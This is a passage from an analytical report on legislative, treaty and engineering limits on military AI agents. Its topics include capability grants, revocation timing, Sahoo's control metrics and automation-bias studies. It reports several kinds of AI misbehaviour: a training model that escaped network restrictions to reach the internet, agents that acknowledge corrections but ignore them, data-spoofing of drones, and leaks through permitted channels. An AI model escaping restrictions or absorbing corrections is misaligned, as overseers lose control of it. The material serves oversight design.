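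The draft also contains outright bans. One forbids AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it does not stop AI from picking nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft also bans lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. These last two bans resemble the limits that Anthropic refused to drop. If they became law, a supplier would have less reason to insist on its own limits.

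The nuclear ban is clear enough that anyone could recognize a violation. The ban on lethal force is much weaker because the department has always decided what "appropriate" means. One critic quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) called writing the directive into law necessary but insufficient, and wanted more detail so that oversight would be "meaningful rather than ceremonial". The draft also does not mention the directive's waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still waive the senior review.

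The House committee's proposal names the agents that planners already use, and the Senate committee's has firmer requirements. A law that applied those requirements to those agents would do more than either proposal alone.

### What survives

As of December 5, 2026, negotiators had not released the final bill, and nobody had publicly said which of these provisions it contained. The bill had moved slowly for reasons unrelated to AI. The Senate failed to open debate on its version on July 14, in a 50–46 vote, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), because Democrats objected to the war in Iran. Eight days later the House passed its bill 216–212, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, under a rule that tied it to a disputed voter identification law.

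On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a vote on a package that may include the defence bill. He said the text might appear that weekend (Richman 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Leaders had by then agreed to attach three measures on chip exports to China (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). If the House provision survives and the president signs the bill this month, the new policy will be due in December 2027.

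### The review that international law already requires

States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already have one duty of this kind. Under Article 36, from which the campaign group takes its name, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances".

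For the coastal drone, lawyers would first ask whether any treaty bans that type of weapon, as one bans lasers designed to blind. They would then ask whether it is indiscriminate by nature or causes needless suffering. Finally, they would look at how the navy plans to use it. They might find it lawful over an empty beach but not over a fishing harbour. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews. American delegates call these Article 36 reviews when they argue that new rules are unnecessary, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at West Point.

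Legal reviews of new weapons are useful, but as advocates of outside limits complain, each state's own lawyers judge its own weapons. States need not publish the results, no international body checks them, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure. States also have not settled whether a system that only ranks targets is a "means or method of warfare".

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

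A treaty could replace dozens of private judgments with a common standard. Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The convention deals with particular weapons by adding protocols. The five adopted so far cover subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but not autonomous weapons.

An expert group has worked on the subject since 2017. In 2019 it adopted eleven principles, including that the law of war applies in full and that nobody can delegate responsibility to a machine. It then negotiated a draft known as the rolling text. In the March 2026 session, several states pressed for language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control" from a weapon's design through its use. According to the Lieber Institute, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of this kind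 or one based on meaningful human control. Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross want rules that ban weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest.

The American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Control describes what a person can do with the machine, so an outsider could ask whether the commander could predict, direct and stop it. Good faith and care describe how the commander made the decision. A commander who honestly and carefully weighed sending the coastal drone out for six weeks could probably meet the American wording, but she would have trouble meeting a requirement for human control, since by the third week she could not say what the drone would attack.

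American delegates make three arguments in every session. They say the law of war already demands human judgment where it matters, in telling soldiers from civilians, weighing civilian harm against military gain and taking precautions. They also say that a fixed standard would hold back American forces against opponents not bound by one, and that commanders, operators and those who approve the weapons remain accountable.

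The first argument explains why new words might be redundant, but not why they would do harm. Delegates argue that they would, because no single threshold can suit every weapon. Mako and Al-Thani, writing for the Lieber Institute, say that a counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less human input than a loitering munition (a drone that circles and then dives on its target) over a city. But "context-appropriate" in the rival wording already allows for that difference. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether anyone outside a government may say that its choice was inappropriate.

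The second argument is an odd reason to reject a treaty, because a treaty is meant to bind opponents too. It makes sense only if they would refuse to sign or would cheat.

On September 4 the expert group adopted its final report by consensus, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report sets out elements for a future instrument but leaves open whether it would be legally binding. A month later, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urged the convention's members to negotiate a binding protocol within one year.

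The convention's members began their five-yearly review conference in Geneva on November 16 and talked through the last night until the morning of November 21. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which drew on The Guardian and the Associated Press. Russia dragged out the talks, and the United States opposed binding rules. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of drone warfare than almost any other state, was among those that supported a protocol or were open to one. The convention decides by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block an agreement.

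Members instead gave the expert group two more years. The group may now develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. The new task goes beyond listing elements, but the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, and any state that objected to a binding treaty this year can object again.

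### Where the EU assigns oversight and where it stops

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 shows what a legislature can require. Suppliers of systems it classes as high-risk, including many that police forces and employers use, must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Suppliers must also help those people stay alert to automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to specific people with the competence, training and authority to do it. When a system identifies someone at a distance by their face or other features, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

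None of this applies to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. A police force that buys an agent to identify suspects will have to choose and train someone to oversee it, but an army that buys the same agent to identify targets will not. If the army then lends the agent to the police, the Act applies to the police use.

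The Act's preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that national security is the member states' responsibility and that international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The EU therefore left limits on military AI to international law, which the Geneva talks have so far failed to extend.

The Act also does little to regulate civilian cyber-defence. Its preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity from the high-risk category for critical infrastructure, so the oversight duties probably would not apply to a power company's network-defence agent.

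### Can such limits hold?

The most serious objection to a treaty is that nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs human approval to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and an order or a software update can remove that requirement overnight.

How much this matters depends on what the two navies in the strait want. If each would most like both to keep a person approving shots, each needs only reasonable confidence that the other is doing so, which regular contact and shared incident reports might provide. If each would rather be the only one operating at machine speed, the agreement needs a penalty for cheating and constant proof of compliance, which is hard to get from software. The ban on blinding lasers has largely held without inspectors, but armies gave up little by accepting it, and machine speed is worth much more to them than those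 lasers were.

Rules about a weapon's visible actions are easier to check than rules about who approved them. Investigators can often establish afterwards that a drone targeted people rather than vehicles, or that it flew for three days without contact with its operators. A ban on weapons that target people is therefore more practical than a general duty of control, though new software could enable a drone designed to target vehicles to target people. Checking compliance is easier within one country. The US Congress, for example, can demand records, question officials under oath and cut off money, even for secret programmes, and its auditors found gaps in the Pentagon's oversight of AI.

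Definitions can also become too narrow or too broad as technology changes. The Geneva talks concern only autonomous weapons, so even a perfect treaty would not cover the agent with the list of forty buildings. China suggested in 2022 that a ban should cover weapons that, among other features, nobody can stop once they have started, but no sensible army wants such a weapon. The House committee's phrase "materially influence" will stay useful longer because it describes a system's effect on a decision, whatever its design. It could also cover a weather forecast, so the department would have to decide which systems count.

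A rule can also stay too strict after the technology improves. William Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he expects trouble with "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion". Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to look at them again. That would suit the testing requirements but not the nuclear ban, which would lapse if an unrelated dispute held up the bill to renew it.

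Some states will stay out of any treaty, and states that join can leave. When talks on landmines under the same convention disappointed them, willing governments agreed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside it in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave because they feared Russia, which the ban did not bind. An autonomous-weapons treaty without the main military powers would face greater strain, since a country whose weapons react more slowly than its enemy's may lose quickly. But this problem does not apply to every limit. A country loses nothing against Russia by keeping AI out of its nuclear launch decisions or refusing to let AI track its own citizens. And where armed groups are the worry, as they are for the UN's human rights office according to News' *Why is the world struggling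 to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a ban could still restrict who makes and sells the weapons.

Legislatures and treaty talks are slow as well. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for 13 years. The 2026 defence act ordered a common method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, but the method is not due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Supporters of the chain of command can fairly say that an army would lose a war at that pace. But short deadlines do not guarantee a rule either, since the executive's own 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed without a public result.

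Slow lawmaking does the least harm to limits that need no technical detail, such as a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, a duty to keep records or a duty to name who authorised an attack. Lawmakers could pass those now and seldom revisit them. They are too far from daily operations to decide, for example, whether an agent at a depot may cut off a server.

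## The view that authority can be given in narrow, revocable grants

Someone closer to the depot has to decide about that server. Supporters of narrow grants think officers should handle this as they have long handled subordinates who may have no time to ask, by giving permission in advance for a stated purpose, within limits, and with a way to revoke it. They accept that a machine will sometimes act on its own, and mainly want to limit the damage it can do before a person notices and stops it.

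### How people have delegated under threat

Rules of engagement are orders that tell forces when, where and against whom they may use force. Air-defence crews work under a compact version with three levels. At "weapons hold", a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. At "weapons tight", it may fire at aircraft it has positively identified as hostile. At "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. A headquarters that expects its own aircraft to return can move every battery from free to hold with one message. The crew still keeps the right to defend itself, but an AI agent has no life to protect, so a headquarters can withdraw all of its authority.

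Mission orders leave more room because they state the result a commander wants and let the subordinate choose the means. A lieutenant ordered to keep a road open until dawn will not flatten the village beside it, although the order doesn't mention the village, because years of shared training cover what the order leaves out. Someone may have to write that limit into an agent's orders.

The most extreme advance permission concerned nuclear weapons. In the 1950s American planners feared that a Soviet strike would kill the president, or cut him off, before he could order a reply. In 1957 President Eisenhower approved advance authority for certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in defined emergencies. The government issued instructions to them in 1959 and kept the arrangement secret for decades. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy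 that a commander who faced a large Russian attack and couldn't reach him could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy apparently left the authority in place, but in 1962 he ordered coded locks for American weapons assigned to NATO, so that crews could not fire them without a code from higher command.

The political scientist Peter Feaver described the "always/never dilemma" in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons. Leaders want the weapons always to work when ordered and never to work otherwise, but measures that help with one goal tend to hurt the other. A lock that requires a code may keep a rogue crew from firing, but the code may also fail to arrive when the weapon is needed. Authorizing commanders in advance makes retaliation more certain, but it also lets a frightened commander fire by mistake.

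The depot faces this dilemma on a much smaller scale. If the grant is too narrow, an intruder spreads through the network while the agent waits for the colonel to wake up. If it is too wide, the agent can close the depot on its own. Eisenhower's commanders never used their authority, and presumably most of them dreaded using it. An agent will use a permission whenever its software selects the permitted action, so the restraint has to be written into the grant.

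### What goes into a grant

Engineers have long worked on access control, the rules that decide which program may open which file. Agents make this harder because nobody can list in advance all the steps an agent will take. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that it is difficult to constrain everything an agent might do, but easier to constrain the resources it can reach. Most designs therefore restrict the agent's use of tools rather than its reasoning.

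*AgentCap* (2026) describes one such guard. Whenever the agent wants to use a tool, it must present a capability token, which is a digitally signed permission slip. A grant for the depot's agent, built along these lines, could have seven parts:

- An identity. The token names one agent, so another program that copies the token cannot use it.
- A scope. The agent may disconnect workstations. Servers are not on the list, so the agent has no means of touching them.
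- Limits on pace and number, such as one disconnection every three minutes and 20 in a night.
- An expiry time. The permission ends at six in the morning unless somebody renews it.
- Conditions for asking a person. The agent must call the sergeant before it cuts off the laptop that schedules fuel convoys, for example, or when the signs of infection conflict.
- Rules about order and combination. The agent must copy a machine's memory before disconnecting it, and may not cut off both terminals in the duty office.
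- A log of each use, which shows what the agent did and under whose grant.

The token needs something to enforce it. In *AgentCap*, a separate program called the gateway checks each request against the token, the remaining budget and any revocation. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) likewise proposes that every request pass through a monitor the agent cannot bypass. These checks are a much firmer limit than a line in the agent's instructions telling it to leave servers alone, which a language model can misread or lose track of.

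A gateway can verify a token's signature without contacting whoever issued it. That is useful on a battlefield with poor communications, but it doesn't help with revocation. If the intruder cuts the link between the colonel and the gateway, the gateway can still check that the token is genuine and unexpired, but it won't receive her message withdrawing it. Expiry is the one form of revocation that needs no message. A one-hour grant limits the harm from a broken link to an hour, but if the link stays down, the agent then stops in the middle of the attack. Choosing an expiry time therefore raises Feaver's dilemma again.

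Agents that start other agents must also not pass on more authority than they hold. *AgentCap* defines this rule for an agent that holds a token for action *a* on resource *r*, with a budget of *b* calls, an expiry time *e*, and permission to hand the authority on *d* more times. The agent may derive a token for a sub-agent only if *a′ = a*, *r′ = r*, *b′ ≤ b*, *e′ ≤ e* and *d′ < d*. Since *d* must shrink at every step, the chain has to end. An agent with *d* = 2 can appoint a sub-agent, which can appoint one of its own, but that last sub-agent cannot appoint any.

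Some token formats have a version of this rule built in, because anyone who holds a token can add a restriction but nobody can remove one. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the usual web standards for acting on someone's behalf, by contrast, can record the full chain of who authorised whom without narrowing the permission at any step. Investigators could use such a record after a disaster, but it would not have prevented the disaster.

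Checking that each sub-agent stays within its parent's permissions is still not enough. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an agent with permission to buy one item gives two sub-agents permission to buy one item each. Neither exceeds its limit, but together they can buy two. At the depot, three sub-agents with a budget of 20 disconnections each could cut off 60 workstations under a grant that allowed 20. The remedy is to reserve part of a shared budget before each action, so that the other sub-agents can't use that part.

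Narrowing a grant also has a limit that engineers cannot remove. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that it can stop an agent from sending data to places outside its grant. But a monitor that ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends cannot prevent a leak through a channel that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. If the depot's agent may send incident reports to a contractor, a report can contain passwords, so a person or a program has to read the reports.

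### Google DeepMind's framework

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, which three Google DeepMind researchers published in February 2026, bases the size of a grant mainly on how much depends on the task and whether anyone can undo the result. An agent can hold a standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, it should get access only when it needs it and only for the length of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. Under this approach, the depot's agent could read network logs at any time but disconnect machines only while an alert is open.

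Under the framework, an agent keeps a permission only while it performs well. If its record suddenly worsens, or a monitoring program flags odd behaviour, a circuit breaker should cancel its tokens and those of every agent below it. The framework also calls for rules about the power to delegate. An agent that is good at a job may be a poor judge of who else could do it, so it may need an outside check before handing part of the job to another agent.

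The researchers propose a stopping point in long chains of delegation, which they call a liability firebreak. There, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or halt and ask the human at the top for new authority. Only the second option makes sense for an army, because a machine cannot be held responsible for what happens.

The principle with the largest consequences for military use is "contract-first decomposition", under which a delegator should hand over a task only if somebody can check the result precisely, and should split harder tasks until each piece can be checked this way. Technicians can examine a disconnected laptop to find out whether it was infected, but there is no quick test of whether a building was a headquarters, and after the strike it may be too late to find out. An army that followed the principle would use agents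 freely in network defence but hesitate to let them choose targets.

The researchers wrote mainly for a commercial economy in which agents bid for work, post bonds and build reputations, and they report no trial of the whole framework. An army could adopt the permission rules without the marketplace. Reputation would be the least useful part to borrow. The researchers warn that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only easy tasks, and a record earned against old attacks may be a poor guide to how it would handle new ones.

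### A framework for military agents

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, March 2026) proposes a framework for military AI agents that treats human control as a quantity that rises and falls during a mission. An agent automatically loses authority as control weakens. Sahoo objects to the habit of treating control as something a system either has or lacks. He lists six ways control of an agent can fail and gives a metric for each.

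| Failure | What happens | What the metric captures |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent takes an order to mean something the operator did not intend | How closely the agent's readings match the intended meanings |
| Correction absorption | The agent acknowledges a correction and carries on much as before | The actual change in behaviour divided by the intended change |
| Belief resistance | The agent's own evidence outweighs the operator's judgment | The widest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence on any key assessment |
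| Commitment irreversibility | Small authorised steps add up to something nobody can undo | A running total of irreversibility, set against a budget |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of what the agent is doing goes out of date | The time since the last confirmed update |
| Cascade severance | One compromised agent puts the others on the defensive until the group stops responding | The share of agents that respond correctly and keep to their orders |

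Software converts each metric to a scale from 0 to 1, and the lowest of the six becomes the Control Quality Score, because an average would let five good results hide one terrible one. Above 0.8 the mission continues normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8 the commander checks more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6 the agent may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4 it may only protect itself and hold its position, and it needs explicit authorisation for each action. Below 0.2 it goes into a safe state, such as returning to base. Software outside the agent enforces the lower levels by taking tools away, so the agent cannot avoid the restrictions by arguing against them.

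Sahoo illustrates this with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. Three drones accept it, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells all the drones to disregard the target. One acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time away, and the score drops to 0.58, which limits every drone to reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's contested beliefs and has it rebuild them from trusted sources. By minute 45, the score is back at 0.86. The example shows how the parts fit together, but it isn't evidence that they would work, because Sahoo chose all the numbers.

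Five kinds of institution share the work. Developers build the controls into the agent, and procurement agencies test them and set thresholds before buying. Commanders set budgets and respond to alerts. National regulators set standards and audit compliance, while international bodies work on common norms and on verifying treaties. This division of work is more specific than what most official documents offer, and it incorporates parts of several rival views in this debate.

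The irreversibility budget is the part that most resembles a grant. Each action gets a score from 0, for something like reading a database, to 1, for something like transmitting a weapons release. The agent adds up the scores and must stop to get new authorisation when the total reaches the commander's budget. Unlike a rate limit, which treats every action alike, this budget lets an agent do many harmless things but very few grave ones.

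The two halves of the scheme do not fit together well, though. Suppose the colonel sets a budget of 2 and each disconnection scores 0.1. She would expect the agent to stop after 20 disconnections. But one of the six metrics is the fraction of the budget that remains, and the overall score equals the lowest metric. After the ninth disconnection, 55 percent of the budget is left, so the score drops to 0.55 and the restricted level freezes the budget, which means she has in effect authorised only nine. Rescaling the metric could fix this, but the flaw suggests that nobody has yet run the scheme on a real system.

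Other metrics are hard to measure during a mission. Testers can compare an agent's reading of an order with a meaning that officers wrote down beforehand, but a commander under fire doesn't write down what she means by each order. The belief metric also measures disagreement between the commander and the drones, regardless of who is right. If the false data had fooled the commander instead of the drones, the same gap would have counted against the drones. Sahoo acknowledges that the metrics need calibration and that the framework could overload operators. He also warns that an enemy could deliberately lower the score to make healthy agents stand idle, which he calls denial-of-governance.

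### The arithmetic of revocation

The power to revoke a grant can offer less protection than it seems to, because the agent can keep acting until its permission is withdrawn. Suppose that one night a routine update makes healthy workstations look infected, and the depot's agent starts disconnecting one every 15 seconds. The sergeant orders a halt, but a technician needs five minutes to log in and withdraw the permission. In that time the agent disconnects 20 more workstations. If the grant had limited it to one action every three minutes, it would have disconnected at most two.

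If an agent must wait *r* seconds between actions and a halt takes *T* seconds, the agent can take at most *T/r* actions, rounded up, before it stops. That is 300/15, or 20, for the unlimited agent and 300/180, or 1.67, for the limited one, which rounds up to two because one action may come right after the order.

A faster halt also helps. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a central system that can stop model jobs across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 18, gives the same figure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. At that speed, the agent that acts every 15 seconds would complete at most three more disconnections, and the slower one at most one.

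*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system in which every research job has an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue before producing output. When a monitor or a person terminates the job, the system refuses all its further requests. The refusal doesn't depend on the job's own code, so a faulty or misbehaving program can't ignore the order. Termination isn't immediate because the system briefly stores each authorisation to cope with the volume of requests, but OpenAI hopes to reduce the delay to zero.

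But the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the job, and noticing a problem and deciding to act can take far longer. On September 20, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a research model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached the internet. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run did not stop automatically as staff expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. In two and a half hours, the depot's agent could disconnect 600 workstations at its fast pace, or 50 at one every three minutes.

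Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. A response that took the full hour plus the 35 seconds would let through 243 fast actions or 21 slow ones. Those targets are for research, and a sergeant on watch would ideally be quicker. But cutting the last step from five minutes to 35 seconds makes little difference if the earlier steps take an hour.

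A cap on the total number of actions limits the damage even if nobody notices a mistake. With a cap of *b*, the worst case is *b* or *T/r* rounded up, whichever is smaller. If the colonel's grant allows ten disconnections a night, a false alarm disconnects at most ten workstations, even if the sergeant is asleep. This is the best argument for putting limits in the grant instead of relying on an off switch.

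Tight limits can slow the response to a real attack. If malicious software infects a new workstation every 30 seconds, it reaches 20 machines in ten minutes, while an agent restricted to one action every three minutes isolates four. The colonel might do better to let the agent cut off ten machines as fast as it can and then wait for a person. A false alarm would still disconnect no more than ten workstations, and the agent could respond quickly to a real attack. She would have to base the limit on how many workstations the depot can lose for a few hours, which she is well placed to know.

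An organisation can also commit to a halt time and test whether it meets it. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), withdrawing a grant cancels the permissions of every agent below it. The software then stops new work and contains actions already under way according to their type of effect. Logs record how long the order took to spread, which actions finished first and which agents could not be reached. If revocation takes longer than the organisation committed to, people step in to handle the incident. An army could rehearse this as a drill and learn its actual halt time before an emergency.

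### What stays out of reach

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* explains that revoking an agent's credential does not withdraw a request the agent has already submitted. Stopping that request requires the cooperation of the service carrying it out, and information that has already reached a recipient cannot be recalled.

Organisational boundaries create a similar problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In a shared system, no organisation can act on the whole system alone. If the depot's agent asks a fuel contractor's agent to hold a delivery, the colonel can stop her own agent, but she needs the contractor to stop the other one.

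Legal revocation can be slower than technical revocation. *Law at the Speed of AI* compares withdrawing an agent's authority to a principal ending an agency relationship at common law, and proposes that revocation invalidate the credentials of all sub-agents without relying on the agent's cooperation. This design is sound, but the proposal also enforces any notice periods in the contract before revocation takes effect. A notice period may be fair to a business partner, but it makes no sense for an agent that is cutting off a depot's computers, so military contracts would need to rule it out.

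### Unforeseen cases and acts nobody can undo

Whoever writes a grant has to guess what will happen. The colonel excluded servers because disconnecting one would stop the depot's work. If the intruder then gets into a server and uses it to reach everything else, the agent is forbidden to disconnect it, even though nothing else would help. The agent calls for a person, and the outcome depends on whether that person can judge the situation in time. The colonel may also make the opposite mistake and allow something that looks harmless, such as disconnecting a printer, without knowing that the printer makes the labels for blood supplies.

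An agent may comply unthinkingly with any instruction that falls within its limits. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows a term from studies of organisations, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. A slightly wrong instruction can pass through several agents in a long chain because each one finds it within bounds. The paper proposes that agents recognise when a permitted request is odd in context and question it. This might work, but it makes safety depend on the agent's judgment again. The limits exist to avoid that dependence, and an opponent will try to mislead the agent.

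Supporters can reply that limits don't have to cover every case. Rules of engagement miss cases too, so armies let people ask for more authority and revise the rules after each surprise. The colonel can add the printer to the list the next morning. This reply holds as long as the surprise caused only tolerable harm, which depends on what the agent can do.

Revoking a drone's authority after it bombs the wrong truck can prevent further strikes but cannot undo the first. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends tighter limits for irreversible tasks, and Sahoo's budget would give a weapons release the highest possible score. This reasoning ultimately leads to a grant that covers one strike, on one target, for a few minutes. A person is then judging each attack, which is what advocates of meaningful human control already wanted. Narrow grants therefore offer the most in work where mistakes are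 easy to repair, such as isolating workstations or jamming a drone's radio link.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the circumstances as well as on the action. A technician can reconnect a laptop in a minute. But if that laptop was scheduling a fuel convoy that leaves at dawn, and a unit at the front runs out of fuel that afternoon, reconnecting it does not undo the harm. A scale that gives every disconnection the same score of 0.1 would not reflect this difference, so someone who knows the depot has to mark the exceptions.

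### Who writes the grant

A well-made token specifies exactly what an agent may do, but not whether the colonel, the Pentagon, Congress or the supplier should decide that. Each of them could write its preferred limits in the same format. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a further layer of permissions that limits what each delegator may grant. These could encode a sensible hierarchy in which Congress forbids some grants outright, the department sets a maximum for each type of unit, and the colonel works within those limits. But somebody has to set the top-level limits, and the other four views disagree about who that should be.

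In Sahoo's scheme, the commander sets the size of the irreversibility budget, but developers also hold some of the power because they build the classification of actions into the agent. If a developer scores a disconnection at 0.05 instead of 0.1, the colonel's budget of 2 allows twice as many disconnections without any change on her part. Procurement agencies are supposed to verify the scores, and regulators are supposed to set minimum standards for them. Developers' scoring deserves as much scrutiny as the commander's choice of budget, and the colonel should see the limit in plain terms, such as "20 workstations".

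Short grants may need renewing too often for anyone to review them properly. If a command runs 100 agents around the clock on one-hour grants, someone has to renew 2,400 grants a day, or one every 36 seconds. No officer can weigh decisions at that rate. The command would probably lengthen the grants or have software renew them, and either choice would weaken the safeguard. The command could keep the workload manageable by using longer grants for harmless tasks and short ones for a few dangerous tasks, provided someone sorts the tasks honestly.

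Grants also tend to grow. Widening them step by step, as Army Cyber Command plans to do, is sensible because nobody could justify wide authority on the first day. But after 30 small extensions, an agent may hold powers that no one would have approved in a single request. Sahoo's commander can replenish a budget as often as he likes, so he could raise a limit of 2 to 40 in one night. A simple precaution would be to refer any extension beyond a fixed total to the next officer up the chain, with a list of all earlier extensions.

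## Whether reviewers can judge an agent's proposals in the time they have

An officer who renews a grant every 36 seconds isn't really considering it, and the same problem arises when an agent asks permission for individual actions. Several positions in this debate depend on someone being able to judge those requests. Commanders promise that a person approves each strike, the Senate committee's draft calls for someone who can step in, and under a narrow grant, hard cases go to the sergeant on watch. Advocates of more autonomy answer that an opponent's software will act while the sergeant is still reading. Armed forces can keep people in the loop with little disadvantage if those people can review requests well at the speed of operations. Otherwise, approval slows a force down without making anyone safer.

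### Ninety seconds or twenty

Suppose an agent that defends a region's depots proposes 120 actions an hour, and a reviewer needs 90 seconds to open the logs behind each one and decide. That is 180 minutes of work every hour, enough to fully occupy three reviewers. If one of them stops to answer the phone, a backlog forms and never clears. A fourth reviewer would give each of them 15 free minutes an hour, but staffing four posts around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes 12 people a day.

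If a reviewer spends only 20 seconds on each proposal, one person can review an hour's 120 proposals in 40 minutes. A command that is short of staff will be tempted to work this way, so it matters how well reviewers can judge a proposal in 20 seconds. Suppose one proposal in ten is wrong, or 12 an hour. A reviewer who catches three-quarters of them lets three through, and a reviewer who catches a quarter lets nine through. Reviewers can also block some of the 108 sound proposals, which leaves infected machines connected during a real intrusion.

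Review time also limits planning staffs. In an Air Force experiment called DASH-2, AI tools wrote ten plans for an air strike in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to write three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. An officer who checked each AI plan for 90 seconds would need 15 minutes for all ten, so the tools would provide more plans to choose from but save almost no time.

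### What experiments show

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could change their answer after an adviser gave an opinion. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as a human analyst or an AI, whether they described it as thoroughly tested, and whether its advice was right.

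After seeing AI advice, people who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a little knowledge and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But participants got only 53 percent of the practice pictures right, barely better than chance, so taking advice was often sensible. They switched answers about three percentage points more often in harder rounds. Those rounds could differ in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the result does not isolate the effect of having less time.

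Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They looked at easier rounds, where a careful person could verify the answer, in which the AI contradicted the participant. Cadets dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 3.9 percent of these trials, and civilians in 9 percent. Both groups made the opposite mistake, keeping a wrong answer when the AI had given them the right one, in about 45 percent of the trials. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. The cadets made 229 mistakes by ignoring good advice and 20 by following bad advice.

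These results suggest that soldiers don't simply obey whatever a screen shows, but the cadets answered ten questions in about 12 minutes, so the study can't show how they would do ten hours into a shift. The AI was also wrong about as often as it was right, whereas a tool that an army fields will be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools of varying accuracy.

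In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 security analysts do their own kind of work, each sorting 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked alone, and another saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible explanation. Analysts working alone missed 17 percent of the dangerous emails whose verdicts he had changed to harmless, while analysts who saw the false verdicts missed 46 percent.

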